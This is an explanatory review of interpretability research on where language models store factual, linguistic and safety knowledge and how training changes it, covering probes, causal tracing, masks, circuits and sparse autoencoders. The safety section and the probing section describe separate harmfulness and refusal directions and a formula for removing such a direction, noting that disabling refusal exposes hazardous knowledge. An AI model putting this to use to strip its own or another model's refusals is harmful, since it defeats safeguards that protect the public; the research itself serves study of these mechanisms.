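# Where language models store factual, commonsense, linguistic and safety knowledge, and how training changes it

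## What counts as knowledge in a language model, and what it means to locate it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on trillions of words, from which it learns things such as capital cities, verb endings and the fact that ice melts. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers don't decide which weights will hold which fact, so researchers who study knowledge localization try to find out afterwards which parts of the network hold a given piece of knowledge, and how later training moves or changes it. The answers are useful for correcting an outdated fact, checking that a model recognises a dangerous request, or removing instructions for making a weapon.

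Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers cannot inspect the leading commercial models in the same way.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and adds something to them. The prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate how the parts work in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is old and tiny, and researchers have studied its insides closely.

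The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt makes five tokens, one per word. Each token gets a vector of 768 numbers, and that vector is the start of the residual stream at its position: a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Its MLP layer, the feed-forward part, then transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

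$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the attention heads and the MLP layer contribute. After the last layer, $L$, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

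$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the stored vectors, $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales $h_L$, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If the model has learned the fact, "Paris" gets a high probability.

The model has to predict "Paris" from the vector at "is", which at first contains nothing about France. Information about the country therefore has to reach that position, and the model has to convert it into the capital. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced both steps on 225 prompts of this kind, made from 15 countries and 15 phrasings. They used a readout called the logit lens, which applies the final formula to the residual stream after each layer to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In GPT-2 small, the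 country's name became noticeable at layer 9 (counting from zero), and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads, one in each of those layers, did the most to carry the country to the final position, and a deep MLP layer moved the vector further towards the capital. The two steps are not fully separate, since one of the heads could already produce some capitals by itself.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has one vector that detects a pattern in the input and another that it writes to the output when the pattern is present, which is why some researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories. Mixture-of-experts models split their MLP layers into many blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token.

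A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, such as the residual stream, exist only while it processes a prompt. Knowledge that persists between prompts, such as facts about France, is therefore stored in the weights, although much of what researchers observe is activations.

### Facts, common sense and language

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They have usually tested whether a model knows the fact by having it fill a gap in a sentence. The problem, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge*, is that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the wording changes. They draw five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. One of the stricter ones requires the model to accept everything that follows from the fact and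 nothing that contradicts it. Most studies require much less, roughly a correct completion. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions, so there is no agreed standard.

A more workable definition comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They collect plausible answers to a question, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and ask how often a score taken from the model ranks the correct answer higher:

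$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

Suppose the correct answers are "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and the wrong ones are London, Lyon and Rome, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the score puts Lyon above "the city of Paris" and gets the other pairs right, the model's knowledge of the fact is 5/6. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives the answer, or internal, from a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. The same model's measured knowledge can be higher with one score than with the other.

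Commonsense knowledge fits this scheme less well. The prompt "If you leave ice cream in the sun, it will" has several good endings (melt, drip, make a mess) and no sharp line between right and wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations such as a book's author or a person's spouse because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. Such relations are convenient to study, which helps explain why so much localization research is about encyclopedic facts.

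Linguistic knowledge covers grammar, word forms and features specific to one language. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has made the verb agree with "keys" rather than with the nearer noun, "cabinet". A model that turns "mouse" into "mice" has produced the correct word form, and one that writes *la table* in French has used the correct gender. Correct outputs alone don't show whether the model relies on linguistic abstraction or on surface patterns in the training text, a question raised in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026).

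A single prediction often draws on several kinds of knowledge at once. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) applied the logit lens to Pythia-70M, a small six-layer research model, on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At the end of training, the leading guess at the last position was a common noun after layer 3 ("business") and layer 4 ("capital"), and the correct city, "Tokyo", only after layers 5 and 6.

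### Recognising harm, refusing, and knowing something dangerous

People use "safety knowledge" for three different things. The first is recognising that a request is harmful, in the sense that the model's activations differ between, say, a request for a phishing email and one for a birthday greeting. The second is a disposition to refuse harmful requests. The third is hazardous subject knowledge that the model's developer doesn't want it to have, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

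Refusal concerns what a model is likely to write, and it doesn't always match whether the model recognizes a request as harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) measures refusal with little compute by adding up the probabilities of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as the first token of "I cannot". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in activation space that tracks harmfulness and another that tracks refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of a vector, and researchers can add more of it to the residual stream to test its effect. Adding the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing how the model classified the request. The group's forum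 summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, notes that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions in aligned models.

Hazardous knowledge is factual and procedural knowledge that differs from other such knowledge only in its possible uses. A model can contain this knowledge but refuse to share it, and anyone who disables the refusal can then obtain it. Disabling refusals does not expose this knowledge in a model that never learned it.

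### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage could add knowledge, move it or change how readily the model uses it. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the whole sequence. The token counts come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | What the model trains on | In Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
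| Pre-training | General text, predicting each next token | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | General text mixed with specialised material such as code and mathematics | 100 billion tokens |
| Continual pre-training (optional) | Further text, typically from one domain only | Not a named stage |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example prompts with model answers | Yes |
| Preference training | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Yes, by direct preference optimization (DPO) |
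| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with a reward for good ones | Yes, largely with rewards that a program can check |

Olmo 3 also has a short stage on long documents after midtraining. The model at the end of that stage is the base model. The last three rows are post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training is shorter, taking about 9 of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

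Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "midtraining" has no standard definition. They define it as an intermediate phase that keeps some general text in the training mixture, and treat continual pre-training as the extreme case with no general text. The difference affects what a model retains. In Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, they found that after fine-tuning, the mixture performed better than a complete switch to code or mathematics, both on the specialised material and on general web text.

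The distinction between base and post-trained models is also imprecise. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, so comparing the model before and after SFT does not capture its first training on instructions.

### Why public checkpoints matter

To see when knowledge appears or moves, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saved during training, because the final model alone can mislead. Okada and colleagues followed "Tokyo" through 38 checkpoints of Pythia-70M. It first became the top prediction at step 8,000, lost that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and had regained it by the end of training at step 143,000. Its final probability was only 8 per cent, so some of the wavering may come from such a small model holding the fact weakly. Still, someone who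 saw only the checkpoints at steps 8,000 and 143,000 would conclude that the model learned the fact once and kept it.

Few developers release enough checkpoints for this. Pythia has 154 for each model, including closely spaced ones in the first 512 steps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of changes around step 1,000, used Pythia and OLMo-2 and excluded several families with sparser checkpoints. OLMo-3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000, TinyLlama's first is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) needed larger models as well as frequent checkpoints, and used OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and the LLM360 models, none above 13 billion parameters.

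Studies of post-training need a copy of the model from the end of each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists model families that offer these copies, including OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Tülu and Zephyr. Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, has no public base version, so only its developer can compare it before and after post-training. The field's knowledge of how models change over training comes from a few families whose developers published the necessary copies, and their training recipes may differ from commercial ones.

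### Three senses of "located"

An August 2026 preprint survey argues that researchers who disagree about whether knowledge has a location are partly answering different questions. It distinguishes three kinds of localization. *Representational localization* means researchers can read the knowledge out of a small set of internal units. *Causal localization* means intervening on a small set of units changes how the model uses the knowledge. *Editable localization* means changing a small region of weights changes the knowledge and little else.

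What counts as "small" depends on the unit, which could be an MLP neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in activation space. A direction counts as one unit even though it may involve every entry of the residual stream.

An example from *MicroLens* (2026) illustrates what each kind of evidence can establish. The prompt asks Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" appears among the top five words in a readout called the J-lens from about layer 7. This is representational evidence, and the depth depends on the instrument, because the state appears in the logit lens only from layer 22. On this evidence alone, "Texas" could be an association that plays no part in the answer. *MicroLens* then swapped "Texas" for "California" at that token, and the model answered Sacramento. This is causal evidence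 that the state represented at that position contributes to the answer.

Neither result identifies which weights to change. The swap altered an activation in a single run, so the model will still place Dallas in Texas the next time someone asks. To make the model place Dallas in California permanently, a researcher would have to change weights and then check that it still places Houston in Texas.

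In the Dallas case the readout and the intervention agree, but a model does not always use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 factual questions. For 9 per cent of the questions, a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe had an advantage because it saw each candidate answer alongside the question, and recognising an answer may be easier than recalling it. Even so, on these questions, information that a researcher could read from the activations had almost no effect on what the model wrote. A layer's causal effect on a fact is also an uncertain guide to whether editing that layer will work well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal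 and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the layers with the strongest causal effect on a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit.

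## How researchers locate knowledge

Some methods for locating knowledge only read a model's activations while it processes a prompt. Others change an activation or switch off a component and measure how the answer changes. Reading activations takes little compute, but only an intervention can show which parts of the model cause the answer, and the choice of intervention can affect where the knowledge appears to be.

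### Probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know at what depth a model represents whether a city is in France. She runs a few hundred sentences about French and foreign cities through the model and saves the residual stream at the last token of each city's name, after one particular layer. She then trains a probe on most of these vectors, usually a linear one:

$$P(\text{French}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

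Here $h$ is the saved vector, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. She then tests the probe on cities outside its training set and repeats the procedure at other layers. If accuracy on the new cities is near chance at layer 2 and near 100 per cent at layer 6, then by layer 6 the residual stream contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

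A simpler alternative needs no training. The researcher takes two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, and subtracts the average activation for one set from the average for the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The result is the difference-in-means direction. If activations had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for $A$ and (1, 1) for $B$, then $d$ would be (2, 0), because the sets differ only in the first entry. The product $h \cdot d$ gives a score for any new prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used harmful and harmless instructions as the two sets. The direction also makes an intervention possible. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the residual stream pushes it towards $A$, and the following step removes the direction altogether, with $\hat d$ standing for $d$ scaled to length one:

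$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Both tools pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful instructions are also longer than the harmless ones, part of $d$ will reflect length, so researchers try to match the sets in every other respect. A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, for instance by predicting a city's country from the spelling of its name.

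The most important limitation of probing, which Gekhman and colleagues encountered, is that a model may not use the information a probe can read. Researchers therefore usually treat a successful probe as a starting point, then change the activation to see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Scoring individual neurons

Attribution methods give each MLP neuron a score for its part in one prediction. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied one such method to BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a prompt with the answer missing, such as a sentence about the capital of France. Let $\bar a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on that prompt, and $P(a)$ the probability of the correct answer when someone sets the neuron's activation to $a$. The score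 is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\, \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program raises the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps, measures the slope of the probability at each step, and adds up the results. When only one neuron is scaled, the integral equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. Gradients save time because the program can scale all of a layer's neurons together and score them in the same few passes. The scores then add up to the effect of switching off the whole layer, but each score may differ from the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

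When neurons are scored on a single prompt, those that respond to its particular wording also score high. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several phrasings of each fact and kept those that scored high on most of them, which they called knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons tended to lower the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them tended to raise it. This is causal evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer, but it doesn't show that they store the fact, and the same procedure also finds neurons for grammatical patterns.

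A second score, the log-probability increase, needs no gradients. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, used it to compare OLMo-7B with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. They took the residual stream $x$, added one neuron's output to it, and compared the probability of the correct token $w$ before and after:

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

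The neuron's output is the vector it writes, $v$, multiplied by how strongly it fires. A mixture-of-experts model also multiplies this by the weight it gives to the neuron's expert. If adding the output raised the probability of "Paris" from 2 to 4 per cent (invented figures), the score would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A rise from 40 to 42 per cent would score only 0.05.

Wang and colleagues extended the score to attention by splitting each head into small units, each with one vector for reading and one for writing, so they could rank heads and MLP neurons on the same scale. However, the score reflects only a neuron's direct effect on the model's prediction. A neuron may score low even if it helps retrieve "Paris" at the word "France" for a later attention head to carry forward.

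### Causal tracing

Causal tracing can detect such indirect contributions. It is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure the change in output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it for facts. The method takes three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
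2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one chosen place the researcher puts back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer in each run, the two quantities of interest are

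$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage one restored activation repairs. One example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The probabilities in this table are invented.

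| Run | Change to the model's activations | P("Seattle"), invented |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | Noise on "Space Needle" | 0.10 |
| Restored (MLP) | Same noise, with clean outputs from the middle MLP layers at the last token of "Needle" | 0.45 |
| Restored (attention) | Same noise, with clean outputs from attention in the same layers at the same token | 0.15 |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The indirect effect of the MLP layers is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, half of the total, and the indirect effect of attention is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. A researcher would conclude that the middle MLP layers do much more than attention to recover "Seattle" at that token. She would then repeat the restored run for other tokens and layers to map the whole model. Some parts of the map are uninformative. For example, restoring the last layer's output vector at the last token always brings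 back the original answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

Meng and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 statements that it completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers, against 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They inferred that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token. Much of the later work on editing facts started from that result.

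Meng and colleagues obtained the figure of 6.6 points by restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring the output of one MLP layer, or of attention in one layer, generally had a negligible effect. The result therefore suggests that information about the subject builds up gradually across a broad band of layers. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer had a larger effect, averaging 8.7 points at layer 15, but the residual stream there already contains everything that the earlier layers have added.

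They also tested whether the restored information had to pass through MLP layers to have its effect. They restored the clean residual stream at an early layer while holding the later MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but it still did when they froze attention instead. This is stronger evidence for the role of MLP layers than the averages alone, because it tests the route the information takes.

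Some prompts also differ from the average. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. The overall pattern was similar in the larger models GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), but attention in the first few layers appeared to matter more than in GPT-2 XL.

A large indirect effect shows that restoring an activation can bring back the answer when the rest of the run is damaged. The model may not need that activation in an undamaged run, since it could reach the same answer another way. Hase and colleagues also found that a large effect doesn't reliably identify the best weights to edit.

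### Choosing how to corrupt a prompt

An indirect effect is always measured relative to a particular way of corrupting the input. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the typical spread of the model's token vectors. When the noise was only as large as the spread, the model could often still identify the subject, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to divide among components. Also corrupting the token after the subject changed the map of effects very little.

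Noise produces vectors that don't occur in ordinary text, so many researchers instead replace the subject with another one, for example by changing "France" to "Italy". The two prompts then differ only in the country, and restoring an activation tests only for what distinguishes France from Italy. This comparison misses components that help the model recognise that the answer must be a capital city, because they do the same thing in both runs. Using noise might reveal these components.

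Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing how the input is corrupted or how success is measured could change which components looked important. Two studies may therefore place a fact in different layers because they used different methods, which answer different questions.

### Learned masks and backup components

Testing components one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. A learned mask searches for the whole set at once. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, gave every attention head and every MLP neuron in a model a switch, and trained the switches while the model's weights stayed fixed. Each switch starts as an adjustable number that the program rounds to on or off, and training adjusts these numbers to reduce a combined penalty:

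$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{necessity}} + \mathcal L_{\text{sufficiency}} + \mathcal L_{\text{specificity}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The target is one fact $f$ in one question format $t$, such as the capital of France as an open question. If $p$ is the normal probability of the correct answer, $p_{\text{off}}$ the probability with the selected components switched off, and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the probability on a corrupted prompt with those components' clean activations put back, the first three terms are, in simplified form:

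$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{necessity}} &= \big(p_{\text{off}}(f,t) - \tau\big)^2\\
\mathcal L_{\text{sufficiency}} &= \big(p_{\text{patch}}(f,t) - p(f,t)\big)^2\\
\mathcal L_{\text{specificity}} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{f' \neq f}\big(p_{\text{off}}(f',t) - p(f',t)\big)^2 + \sum_{t' \neq t}\big(p_{\text{off}}(f,t') - p(f,t')\big)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The necessity term is small when switching off the selected components lowers the probability of the correct answer to chance, $\tau$, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for a four-option multiple-choice question. The sufficiency term is small when those components alone restore the answer after the researcher replaces "France" with meaningless letters. The specificity term penalises damage to other facts in the same format and to the same fact in other formats. A similar term penalises restoring those other facts and formats along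 with the answer. The sparsity term keeps the selection small.

Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five phrasings of a question and tested it on two others. They found masks that largely met all these conditions in OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Masks for the same fact in different formats usually selected different components. The researchers had barred each new mask from reusing components from earlier masks for the same fact, but the masks barely overlapped even without this rule.

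A successful mask shows that a suitable set of components exists. Other sets might work equally well, and Elhelo and colleagues did not count them. They also caution that a set that restores the answer may not store the whole fact, because components outside it may contribute too. They tested only facts that the models already answered well in every format, so the results are weaker evidence about obscure facts.

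Switching off a component, called ablation, can make its role seem larger or smaller than it is. The role seems smaller when another component takes over. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a group of attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they switched these heads off, other heads that had contributed little before began to do the same job, and the model still mostly got the name right.

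Ablation can also overestimate a component's role. Setting an activation to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and the model may then fail to answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the fact. For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, Elhelo and colleagues guarded against this by adding a term to the mask's objective that rewards moving probability to the wrong options. The model then still answers the question, but incorrectly, as one would expect if it had lost only the fact.

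### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of the model that reproduces one behaviour. To find one, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (or single neurons) and whose edges carry one node's output to another. In edge patching, they replace what passes along a single edge with its value from a corrupted run. If the answer barely changes, they delete the edge and try the next. The remaining edges form the circuit, and researchers can then check whether it produces the behaviour by itself.

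Models have so many edges that this can take a long time. Edge attribution patching estimates the result instead. If $z$ is the vector that passes along an edge and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, then the effect of patching the edge is roughly

$$\Delta M \approx (z_{\text{corrupted}} - z_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}$$

Scoring every edge takes only one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass to compute gradients. The estimate assumes that the answer responds linearly to each change. This can fail badly when, for example, the model is so confident that small changes have no effect but a large one would.

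Information flow routes trace an output back through the model without corrupting anything. Starting at the output token, the method estimates how much each edge into a node contributed to the vector there, keeps the edges whose contribution is above a threshold, and repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. Because nothing in the model changes, backup components don't start to compensate. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) used this method to follow OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints and the final model, since patching at so many points would have taken a lot of compute.

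However, a component can contribute a lot to a vector without contributing to the fact. The route behind "Ottawa" will include components that would do the same thing for any capital city, and the method cannot separate them from components specific to Canada without a second prompt for comparison. Hakimi and colleagues therefore compared the routes for many facts and tokens to see which components appear everywhere and which appear only for certain answers. This sorting depends on the cut-off, and they assigned an attention head to a role if its average activity in the relevant routes exceeded 10 per cent but required 90 per cent for an MLP layer. The resulting numbers of heads and MLP layers are therefore not directly comparable.

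### Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of neurons

A neuron may serve several unrelated functions, which complicates every method that assigns facts to neurons. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. If so, a neuron that scores highly for (France, capital, Paris) might also help represent many other concepts, and changing it would damage them.

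Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to untangle the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. It converts each activation $h$ into a long list of features $f$, of which only a few are active at a time, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

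$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second part, which adds up the features' activations, keeps most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "French cities". To test the label, they can add the feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the residual stream, or remove it, and see how the output changes.

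The features are one way to describe the model's activations, and the model itself contains no list of them. Changing the dictionary size or $\lambda$ changes the features, and may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. The rebuilt activation is also approximate, so it may lack something the model relies on. A fact that occupies one feature could therefore still involve many neurons and weights, which matters for editing it.

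In 2026, several researchers questioned whether this translation is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used gradients to trace circuits of neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples of superposition. He estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and presents the new estimate as preliminary because it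 depends on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as one job.

The number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends on whether researchers examine its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic, but it adds the token "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. When they examined neurons' outputs, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

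Facts are hard to locate even when individual neurons are interpretable. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Many neurons are also in use at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A forum reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error when testing 23 open models. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5 per cent in the largest against 37.9 per cent in the smallest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons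 per token as the smallest.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain how all of a model's components work together. In December, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) wrote that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Checking a method on an untrained model

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The scan covered so many spots that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analyses had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has the same problem, because a search through every neuron, layer and token position involves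 a huge number of comparisons. It cites cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had not learned anything.

Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. One such test compares the trained model with an untrained copy. In a hypothetical example, a probe for French cities is 90 per cent accurate on the trained model and 85 per cent accurate on the untrained one. Most of its accuracy then comes from the tokens in the cities' names and the probe's own training, and only the other five percentage points could reflect anything the model learned about France.

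## How a trained model stores and recalls a fact

A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". On the standard account, the early layers assemble the tokens of "Beats Music" into one subject. MLP layers then add information about that subject, such as its industry and owner, to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Later, attention heads extract the owner and move it to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set out most of this account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, building on the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) showed in *Summing Up The Facts* that the last step combines several partial mechanisms.

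### MLP layers as key-value memories

The arithmetic of an MLP layer makes it a plausible place to store facts. In its basic form, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, and each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are rows of the weight matrices $K$ and $V$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well $x$ matches the key. The function $f$, often ReLU, turns a poor match into zero. The neuron then adds $v_i$, scaled by $f(x \cdot k_i)$, to the residual stream.

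Suppose a model's vectors have three entries and its vocabulary has two words. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the rescaling step before the prediction.

- The residual stream for a prompt about France is $x = (2, 1, 0)$. The stored vectors for the two words are $(0, 1, 1)$ for "Paris" and $(0, 1, -1)$ for "Rome". Both words score 1, so each has a probability of 50 per cent.
- One neuron has the key $(1, 1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 0, 0.1)$. The match is $2 + 1 = 3$, so the neuron adds $3 \times (0, 0, 0.1) = (0, 0, 0.3)$.
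- The residual stream is now $(2, 1, 0.3)$. "Paris" scores 1.3 and "Rome" 0.7, and the probability of "Paris" rises to about 65 per cent.
- For a prompt about Italy with $x = (-2, 1, 0)$, the match would be $-1$. ReLU turns this into zero, and the neuron adds nothing.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this interpretation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and gave human experts the 25 passages that most strongly activated each one. The experts found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

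The evidence about values was weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to only 3.5 per cent, although chance would give 0.0004 per cent. A typical passage also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from every individual neuron's. The key-value formula therefore describes how an MLP layer works but does not imply that each neuron holds one fact.

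Many current models use a variant of the formula. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe the gated MLP layers of Llama and Mistral models. Each neuron in these layers has two vectors that read the input, and the layer multiplies their results to set how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron still writes a single value.

### From the subject's name to the answer

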